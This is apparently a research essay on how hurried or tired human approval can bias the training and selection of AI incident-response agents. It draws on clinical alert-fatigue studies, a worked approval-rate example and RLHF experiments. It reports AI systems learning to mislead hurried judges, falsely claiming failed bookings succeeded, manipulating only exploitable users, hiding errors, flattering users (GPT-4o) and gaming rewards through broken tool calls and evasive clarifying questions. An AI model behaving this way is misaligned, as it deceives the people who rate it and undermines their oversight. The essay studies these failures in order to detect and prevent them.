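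Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. On this scale, a fall of 100% means that people no longer distinguish emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that they worry more about the wrong patients. Misleading predictions hurt performance even in cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that they were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Showing participants the underlying data hardly helped. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

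Training physicians to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones.

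One result is more encouraging for companies that collect ratings. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the answer was biased, their diagnosis usually stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning made no difference. Yet they were far more likely to rate biased answers negatively, although the estimated size of this effect is very imprecise. Engineers' ratings may therefore reflect doubts that don't show in their actions. This only helps if engineers give ratings, and the physicians were asked for one each time.

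Clinicians ignore most alerts on the wards but follow bad ones in experiments, most likely because of the machine's track record. Most hospital alerts are irrelevant, so clinicians learn to dismiss them, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Ancker and colleagues mention a related idea from psychology, probability matching, in which people adjust how often they respond to a signal according to how often responding is useful. If engineers behave the same way, their approval of a proposal would depend partly on how good the agent's previous proposals were, and a reliable agent would receive its least careful feedback on its rare mistakes.

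### Models trained on clinicians' responses

A few hospitals have trained models on these responses to show fewer alerts. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes SmartCDS, a model built to reduce shingles vaccine reminders in a New York hospital system. The label was whether the clinician interacted with the reminder or ordered the vaccine during the visit. Postponing the reminder counted as an interaction, so the label measured attention to the reminder rather than whether the patient needed the vaccine.

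SmartCDS ranked reminders using details about the patient and the clinician, including how often that clinician had responded before. In tests on past data, clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the reminders it ranked in the bottom half. The hospital then switched it on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. SmartCDS suppressed 43.67% of potential reminders. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines a week with the system on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

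Counting vaccine orders would have revealed a large loss of vaccinations, but it couldn't rule out a small one or show whether the suppressed reminders were correct. A shingles reminder can be correct for an eligible patient even if the clinician has no time for it that day. Because the model learns from each clinician's habits, it may also hide the most reminders from the clinicians who most need them.

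Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how clinicians would have responded to reminders they never saw. Because the model retrained every day, the missing responses affect what it can learn as well as how well anyone can evaluate it. If it wrongly hides a reminder, clinicians don't see the reminder and can't correct the mistake by clicking. The weeks with the system off provided the missing responses, and a permanent system would need something similar, such as showing a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise hide.

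Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, went further in learning personal preferences. They trained models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The models predicted whether the physician accepted or rejected each alert, using inputs that included the physician's identity. Given one accepted and one rejected alert at random, the best model would rank the accepted one higher 94% of the time. They suggest silencing or softening alerts that a physician is likely to reject, and sending a weekly email about them.

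They did not check whether the rejected alerts were right. They also observe that acceptance depended heavily on the individual physician, regardless of how accurate the alerts were. That makes the high score less reassuring, because a model can score well by correctly predicting a careless physician's responses. The weekly email would let physicians review what they had missed, but the patient might already have taken the drug.

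There is still little evidence from use in hospitals. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten studies of AI for improving medication alerts. Only two of the systems were in use in a hospital, and nobody had tested any of the ten on data from elsewhere. Two of the ten, including the Taiwanese one, predicted users' responses. Others looked for prescription errors directly or learned from past recommendations about prescriptions. Those recommendations are closer to considered judgements than dismissed pop-ups are.

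### Differences between prescribing and software operations

A doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert appears, so the easiest way to continue working is to override it. When an incident-response agent proposes an action, the engineer's easiest response is to approve it. Hurried feedback therefore leans towards rejection in hospitals, but probably towards approval for agents. The hospital pattern applies more directly to agents that decide which alerts deserve attention. If such an agent learns from engineers' dismissals, it could hide real failures, much as a model trained on overrides could hide the kidney alerts.

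Operations teams can find out much sooner than hospitals whether a response to an alert was right. Kidney damage from a drug may take days to appear and may look like the patient's existing illness, while the leaking login service fails again within about two hours of a restart. Park and colleagues had to read charts to learn what happened after a doctor's first response, but an operations team can often check automatically whether the alert came back or someone later applied a different repair. Faults that slowly corrupt data are harder to check for, since they may stay hidden for weeks.

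Many mistakes in software are also easier to undo than a wrong dose of a drug. Engineers can usually reverse a bad configuration change, but they can't restore deleted data without a backup, and one wrong action may affect every customer at once, while a wrong prescription usually affects one patient. Lower stakes could also make people less careful. The emergency doctors overrode more alerts for their least ill patients, and engineers may check less when an incident looks minor. Minor incidents are common, so they could supply much of the feedback an agent learns from.

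Hospitals often have a pharmacist check a prescription before the patient receives the drug. At night, one on-call engineer may approve the repair, judge the result and close the ticket, with a postmortem only if the incident was serious. Adding a reviewer would help, but reviewers need an agreed standard. Even with written criteria, Park's reviewers often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded appropriately. Engineers reviewing an old incident would have detailed telemetry, but for many failures there would be no published guideline on the right repair.

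## A worked example of training on hurried approval

This example shows how hurried approval could lead a company to prefer the worse of two agents, and how often engineers would have to check the agents' work to prevent it. The numbers are invented, except where a source is named.

Suppose a billing service leaks memory more slowly than the login service. It runs out of memory at one in the morning, and the on-call engineer approves the agent's proposal to restart it. The alarm clears in two minutes. The engineer gives the agent a good rating and goes back to bed. The problem returns nine hours later, when a colleague is on call, and nobody changes the rating.

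Real leaks can last much longer. *RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft Azure's system for dealing with memory leaks, which usually last days, weeks or even months. Restarting a process took a median of 1.62 seconds, while collecting the memory snapshots used to find a leak's cause took a median of 61 minutes. An engineer who rates a diagnosis after ten minutes will rarely have seen those snapshots.

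Repairs that leave the cause in place are also common. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues) reports that code or configuration bugs caused about 40% of the Microsoft cloud incidents studied, and that engineers mitigated nearly 80% of those without fixing the code or configuration. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, but only 7.6% of fixes were code changes.

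### When the worse agent gets more approvals

In this example, two agents handle such incidents. The thorough agent is right 80% of the time, but its reports are long and include its doubts, so they convince a hurried reader only 70% of the time. The plausible agent is right 60% of the time, and its reports convince the same reader 95% of the time.

Let c be the probability that the engineer checks the agent's work. An engineer who checks approves only correct work, and one who doesn't check approves whatever is convincing. The approval rates are then:

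Thorough agent: 0.8c + 0.7(1 − c)

Plausible agent: 0.6c + 0.95(1 − c)

| Share of work the engineer checks | Thorough agent's approval rate | Plausible agent's approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 79% | 63.5% |
| 56% | 76% | 76% |
| 30% | 73% | 84.5% |
| 0% | 70% | 95% |

Setting the two formulas equal gives 0.2c = 0.25(1 − c), so 0.45c = 0.25 and c is about 0.56. If engineers check less often than this, the worse agent gets more approvals.

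In general, let D be how much more often the thorough agent is right, and V how much more often the plausible agent is convincing. The threshold is

c* = V / (V + D).

If the thorough agent were right only 65% of the time, D would fall to 0.05 and engineers would have to check 83% of the work. But if the more accurate agent is at least as convincing as the other, V is zero or negative, and any amount of checking puts the more accurate agent ahead.

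Some companies already use approval rates to decide which tools to keep. *Automated Root Cause Analysis System for Complex Data Products* (2024) describes a system in which engineers rate automated diagnostics thumbs up or down, and the system can disable any whose approval rate falls too low. If the cut-off were 75% and engineers checked 30% of the work, such a rule would disable the thorough agent and keep the plausible one. The system also assigns a task to the disabled diagnostic's owner, who might notice the mistake.

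If an agent stores approved repairs in memory, how many of those repairs are wrong matters more than how the agents rank. Suppose each agent's wrong reports are as convincing as its right ones. If engineers check 30% of the work, about 31% of the plausible agent's approved repairs are wrong, compared with 13% of the thorough agent's. If they check 90%, the plausible agent's figure falls to 6%.

### Relapses that come after the rating

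A check counts towards c only if it could have revealed the mistake, so confirming that the alarm has cleared doesn't count. Suppose engineers check 90% of the work, but in 40% of incidents the fault hasn't had time to return, so they judge the work by how convincing the report is. Then c is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, just below the threshold, and the plausible agent leads by 76.1% to 75.4%.

Rating later would help. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) found that 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, so a rating given after three weeks would reflect most relapses. By then the engineer may have forgotten the details, but an automated check could record whether the fault returned. Later ratings can differ greatly from immediate ones. In a shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people rated a chatbot trained on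 immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 straight after using it, and 2.65 once they learned whether their purchase met their requirements.

### What the threshold depends on

The example's most important assumption is that an agent can be convincing without being right, and there is some evidence for this. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident-response agent at Meta that identified the exact root cause in 45% of scored cases and a useful direction in 60%. Its average score for groundedness, meaning how well valid evidence supported its claims, was 80%. So an agent can support its claims fairly well and still often miss the exact cause. The example also assumes that a less accurate agent would be more convincing, which these results don't show.

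The example also assumes that engineers who check always reach the right verdict. If they are wrong 20% of the time, D falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and the threshold rises to about 0.68.

Engineers may also check one agent more often than the other. Suppose a confident report discourages checking, so that engineers check 75% of the thorough agent's work and 45% of the plausible agent's. The average is 60%, which is above the original threshold, but the plausible agent still leads by 79.3% to 77.5%. A company could look for this difference in its logs by counting how often engineers opened the evidence before approving each agent's work. That would give only an upper limit on c, because engineers may open a graph without checking it.

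### Why random mistakes do less harm

Some mistakes favor neither agent, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose each label has a probability e of flipping from approval to rejection or the reverse. An agent that would otherwise have approval rate a now gets

e + (1 − 2e)a.

The difference between two agents' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the better agent stays ahead as long as e is below one half. For example, if engineers check everything and e is 0.3, the thorough agent scores 62% and the plausible one 54%.

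Training on these labels requires more data. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) derives the same factor for reinforcement learning from comparisons, and notes that the variance of each label doesn't shrink with the signal. The amount of data needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², a rate that *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) also derives for learning from mislabelled comparisons. For e = 0.3, this is about six times as much data.

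Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the bias from hurried approval. If engineers check 30% of the work and rate each agent 100 times, the thorough agent has about a 2% chance of coming out ahead by luck. With 10,000 ratings each, that chance is close to zero, so the company will almost certainly rank the less thorough agent higher.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for RLHF when human judges see only part of what happened. Even with unlimited comparisons and well-rested judges, training favors whatever looks best to them. In the paper's example, an assistant installing software can hide error messages from the user. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide them.

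An overall error rate can hide the problem. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training in which a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. It defines J as the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts. In the paper's model, training improves accuracy if J is positive, doesn't change it if J is zero and lowers it if J is negative.

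If each of the two agents handles half the incidents and engineers check 30% of the work, the engineers approve about 87% of correct work and 61% of incorrect work. J is therefore about 0.26, and training should succeed. If those error rates applied equally to both agents, the thorough one would lead in approval by 81% to 76%. Instead it trails by 73% to 84.5%, because the engineers are more lenient towards the plausible agent's reports. This violates the assumption behind the rule based on J, that errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

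In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by training language models on arithmetic with faulty checkers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write fake program output and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes.

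Training doesn't always amplify systematic errors, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no amplification with software tests that naturally let some faulty programs through, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude from 58 studies that the most dangerous errors are false approvals that a model can learn to trigger. Hurried approval probably belongs in this category, because writing a confident, tidy report seems easy to learn.

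Random errors can also do more damage than the formula suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite one model that collapsed when 30% of labels were flipped, although J was 0.4 and in theory learning should only have slowed. Another model still trained well with 40% flipped.

### Ratings missing from severe incidents

Suppose the company has 80 routine incidents and 20 severe ones. Engineers rate 40% of the routine incidents but only 5% of the severe ones, since they tend to skip ratings on the worst nights. That produces 32 routine ratings and one severe rating, so severe incidents supply only about 3% of the ratings even though they are 20% of the incidents.

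Now suppose the plausible agent is right in 70% of routine incidents and 20% of severe ones, which still averages to 60%. The thorough agent is right in 80% of both. Even if engineers check everything they rate, the plausible agent scores about 68%, because nearly all its ratings come from routine incidents. D shrinks from 20 points to less than 12, and if V stays the same, the threshold for c rises from 0.56 to 0.68.

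*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) discusses a standard remedy, which is to estimate quality separately for each group and then weight the groups by their true shares. Here, the severe group would get a weight of 20%, but it contains only one rating. Even if the routine estimate is exactly right, the plausible agent scores either 56% or 76%, depending on that rating. With ten times as many incidents, there would be about ten severe ratings and the estimate would be much steadier. More data helps here as long as severity alone determines which incidents engineers rate.

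Weighting fails if an engineer's likelihood of rating a severe incident also depends on how well the agent did. The same ratings could then come from a good agent when many satisfied engineers didn't respond, or from a bad agent when many dissatisfied engineers didn't. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this with simulated feedback on a public dataset. Their methods missed the true average by 22 to 33 percentage points when given little prior information about response rates. Rough knowledge of how often people give a thumbs up, and how much more often they give a thumbs down, reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

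The direction of the bias varies between companies. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed language model whose quality was 34% according to raw ratings but 83% after correcting for dissatisfied users responding more often. Azure's company policy required only high-severity tickets to be resolved, so records of minor incidents were more likely to be incomplete. Lou and colleagues also found that developers sometimes dealt with a leak without updating its ticket.

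Treating silence as rejection doesn't solve the problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with an answer without doing anything that registers as approval.

### Auditing a random sample

A company can correct both problems by auditing a random sample of incidents, rated or not, and giving engineers enough time to establish what happened in each. Auditors should choose the sample before looking at the ratings, since an audit of complaints alone would miss most mistaken approvals.

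To correct an average, the company subtracts the rating from the auditor's verdict in each sampled incident and adds the average difference to the overall approval rate. In the case where engineers rate everything but check only 30% of it, a large enough audit would lower the plausible agent's score by 24.5 points, from 84.5% to 60%, and raise the thorough agent's by 7 points, from 73% to 80%. Incidents without ratings need their own audits, because there is no rating to correct.

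The time needed for auditing depends on how precise the answer has to be. With 50 audits per agent, the 20-point difference between the agents has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the company could barely tell which is better. At Google's estimate of six hours per incident, the 100 audits would take 600 hours, though an audit that establishes only the cause should take less time. If both agents investigated the same incidents, each audit could grade both, halving the work.

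Engineers check so little of the work that their original ratings add almost nothing to the audits. For the plausible agent, averaging the auditors' verdicts alone would be about as precise as combining them with the ratings, and for the thorough agent it would be more precise. If engineers checked 90% of the work, the ratings would be much more useful, and with plenty of them the company would need only a sixth to a quarter as many audits for the same precision.

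A simple random sample of 50 incidents would contain about ten severe ones. The company could audit a larger share of severe incidents, then reduce their weight when calculating the average. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) offers some theoretical support for targeting audits this way. If feedback is biased in only some situations, identifying those situations and collecting reliable feedback in them can overcome the bias. For the billing service, the company would audit slow leaks more often than failures that return within minutes.

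Auditors also have to establish whether the cause of the incident is still there after the repair. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes an incident-response system whose developers randomly sampled 150 of 10,492 incidents and asked three on-call engineers to rate the reports for consistency, clarity, relevance and rationality. Random sampling avoids the problem of missing ratings, but these qualities have more to do with whether a report is convincing than whether it is right.

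Ghosh and colleagues note that telemetry may expire and that some incidents never receive a definitive root cause. Auditors should therefore save the telemetry immediately but wait to give a verdict until the fault has had time to return. They should record unresolved cases as unresolved, because dropping them could make the agent look better than it is.

Correcting an average helps a company choose between agents, but it doesn't correct the individual labels used in training. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to correct training on a larger set of biased AI labels, and gets better results than mixing the two. A company could try the same approach, using audits to correct training on hurried ratings.

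The number of audits training would need is uncertain. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the cases where learning had stalled, but only slowed the collapse in the worst case. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse. If incident-response agents needed anything similar, engineers would have to audit about half of the training incidents, which an overloaded team could hardly do.

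## Experiments with models trained on the approval of hurried or easily misled judges

The worked example compared two finished agents. Training on approval could also make a single agent more convincing without making it more accurate. Researchers have tested this with models that answer questions, write programs and chat, but nobody appears to have tested it on an operations task.

### Judges with three or ten minutes

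In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF and then asked people with limited time to judge their work. In the first task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

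Wen and colleagues trained their models on automated rewards, not on the hurried judges' verdicts. For the questions, they used two reward models. One had learned from earlier human verdicts on the same kind of task, given without a time limit, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest of its hidden tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Rewarding an incident-response agent when the alert clears is similar, because a bad repair can also clear the alert.

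| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' real accuracy. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, against 540 for the untrained model's) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that judges look for. One of its wrong programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of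 the hidden tests, and its error was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and judges' mistaken approvals rose much less. On question-answering tasks, though, the models' explanations were often unconvincing and left judges unsure, so a hurried engineer might well underrate an agent trained this way.

### A failed replication

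In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reran part of this experiment and found serious flaws. The original training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which they estimate left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the model being trained chose the same letter about 98% of the time. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the main way left to raise its reward was to argue better.

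They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This undermines the question-answering result more than the programming one. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end and that programs had a tight length limit, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of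 the programming effect.

That version includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that companies with less computing power often cut inputs, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned this. The critics have the better case about RLHF in general, because a competent developer would give the models the text. But the reply is more plausible for on-call work. An engineer who approves a report without opening the logs has about as little information as a reward model without the story, and the agent may also lack evidence if the telemetry has expired. Training on approval is most likely to reward persuasion when the engineer hasn't checked the logs and the agent lacks evidence too.

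Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with current models. Researchers still rely on the original, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) calls it the closest earlier result to its own study of invented citations.

### When only a few users are easy to mislead

Wen's models had no information about who would judge them, but a deployed agent often does. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model does with such information. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Another language model played the users and gave thumbs up or down. Training made responses with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, and the process was then repeated with the updated model.

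Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation the team tried. In one, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs down to honest reports of the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book. An incident-response agent would be doing much the same if it reported a successful restart after the command had failed.

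Williams and colleagues then trained a model on therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging a harmful habit. The description of each user gave some clue to whether they would do so. The model learned to encourage the habit in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), it scored the same as before training.

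The experiment suggests an untested hypothesis about on-call work. An incident-response agent may be able to see who is on call, what time it is and how many incidents are open. If tired engineers approve reports that rested ones would reject, the agent could learn to write careful reports by day and confident, shallow ones at night. The average approval rate wouldn't reveal this, nor would an evaluation that used only daytime incidents. A company could check for it by giving the agent the same past incident several times, changing only the hour and the engineer's name.

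Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked well. They mixed in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, which improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

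These users were invented, and the team concedes that one of its four settings was unrealistic. The results do not depend on a single model, since Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems. They show what training on exploitable feedback can do, but provide little evidence of how often real people give such feedback.

### Thumbs-up data in deployed products

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the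 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI published no experiment that separates these changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The company said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

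The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

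OpenAI's A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training. A company that trains an incident-response agent on engineers' approvals and then compares versions by approval rate would have the same trouble detecting bad behavior that engineers approve. OpenAI now says it will block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

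*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test with real users at Meta. The researchers trained a reward model to predict when a user would respond to Meta's chatbot with a heart, which users did for about 0.1% of messages. They added this reward to existing ones for helpfulness and safety, and compared two models trained this way with an otherwise identical model trained without it. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the model with a small weight on the new reward, and 28% more to the model with three times that weight. Both models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

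Too much weight on hearts also produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they close a conversation, so the training rewarded goodbyes. Engineers, too, tend to rate an agent when they close an incident, so it could learn to make incidents sound finished.

Meta was more cautious with its social chatbots. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict five kinds of user response, but Meta kept only the predictions of whether the user continues the conversation and whether they give a thumbs up. Meta used these to choose good examples for fine-tuning, and the paper calls their effective use in reinforcement learning an open research question.

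Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is the deployed case closest to incident response because software developers supply the feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor converts developers' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Training on hurried professionals' reactions can therefore improve an agent, at least when the reward includes what they later do with its work.

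Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as failures. The model also later began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward when monitoring showed this problem. An incident-response agent could learn something similar if its company trained it only on completed investigations, because it would get no penalty for leaving a difficult incident unresolved.

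Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get work done and will complain when a trick gets in the way, so each one becomes a bug report. That is plausible when a coding agent stops editing, but an engineer who is satisfied with a wrong diagnosis won't complain. Cursor and Meta show that models still exploit flawed rewards from users, but neither measured whether people began to approve more wrong work, as the judges in Wen's study did.

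### What hurry and fatigue do to labels

Wen's judges all worked under the same time limits, so the study can't show how much hurry contributed to their mistakes. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time. People with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of their material. Among them, however, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. Extra time may therefore help engineers less if they spend it reading the agent's own explanation.

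There is little evidence on tired labelers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two of them, and their agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became more common. Runs of approvals from on-call engineers would be harder to interpret, because an engineer who carefully approves 90% of proposals will produce runs of ten approvals on average.

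Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why such effects might not cancel out. They let the score r that a person gives an output depend on that person's state s, such as rested or strained. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states in the data:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, s) − r(B, s))).

Averaging ratings across many people removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors caused by a strain that most raters share. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help find these shared errors, because two exhausted engineers may make the same mistake.

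Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have not run an experiment. They note that preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task. Operations teams are better placed to test it because their paging systems already record when each engineer was woken and how many incidents were open.

The labels that matter most to a reward model may be the ones people find hardest to judge. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models on public preference data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when Wu reversed those on the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when Wu reversed those on the clearest pairs. For an on-call engineer, a close pair would be two plausible causes that fit the same graph.

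Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it picks the answer that people preferred, but this check missed much of the damage. With 10% of labels reversed at random, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once Wu had reversed about 16% of labels for one model and 33% for the other. As the labels got worse, the smaller model also relied more on length as a sign of quality.

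Wu also asked fifty people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many justified the response they hadn't chosen. If an agent drafts an engineer's correction and asks for confirmation, the engineer may likewise confirm a diagnosis they never made, and a fluent written reason would not be evidence that they had checked it.

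Researchers could also study the problem by simulating overloaded engineers. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses automated overseers, including one with a limited attention budget, to decide when a person would step in to correct an agent. A human annotator agreed closely with the rule-based overseer, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But no one compared the limited-attention overseer's changing behavior with that of real people, and its results were unstable in samples of 30 episodes. In a second test of 60 episodes, just three wrong key presses by the annotator lowered measured agreement from 0.92 to 0.79 until the researchers corrected them.

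### Remedies in reward modeling

Many technical remedies assume a different kind of carelessness from hurried approval. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), on assessing and paying annotators, assumes that a person either judges an example carefully or picks a label at random. As in the worked example, random labels leave the better agent ahead, while approving whatever sounds right can put the worse one ahead.

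Methods that use response time could make the problem worse. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) build on a psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence for an option until they decide, and does so faster when their preference is stronger. These methods therefore treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. That often holds when people choose between foods, for example. But an engineer who wants to go back to bed also clicks quickly, and these methods would count that click as strong approval. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) allows for labelers who want different things, which is a separate problem from one engineer judging less carefully at night.

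Changing the rating form is simpler. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who must give a rating will do so even when they are unsure, and recommends asking about specific qualities separately. An incident form could ask separately whether service is back and whether anyone has established the cause, and allow "don't know yet" as an answer to both. An engineer at 3 a.m. could then answer the first question without endorsing the diagnosis.

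A company can also check what its reward favors before training on it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which finds that whether training makes a model agree with users more or less depends on whether agreement already goes with higher reward in the model's answers before training. The same should apply to other habits. If an agent's more confident reports earn higher rewards whether or not they are right, training will probably make it more confident. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* team does a practical version of this check by comparing features such as length, formatting and emoji use in preferred and rejected answers. An operations team could compare how often approved and rejected reports mention uncertainty or recommend a restart.

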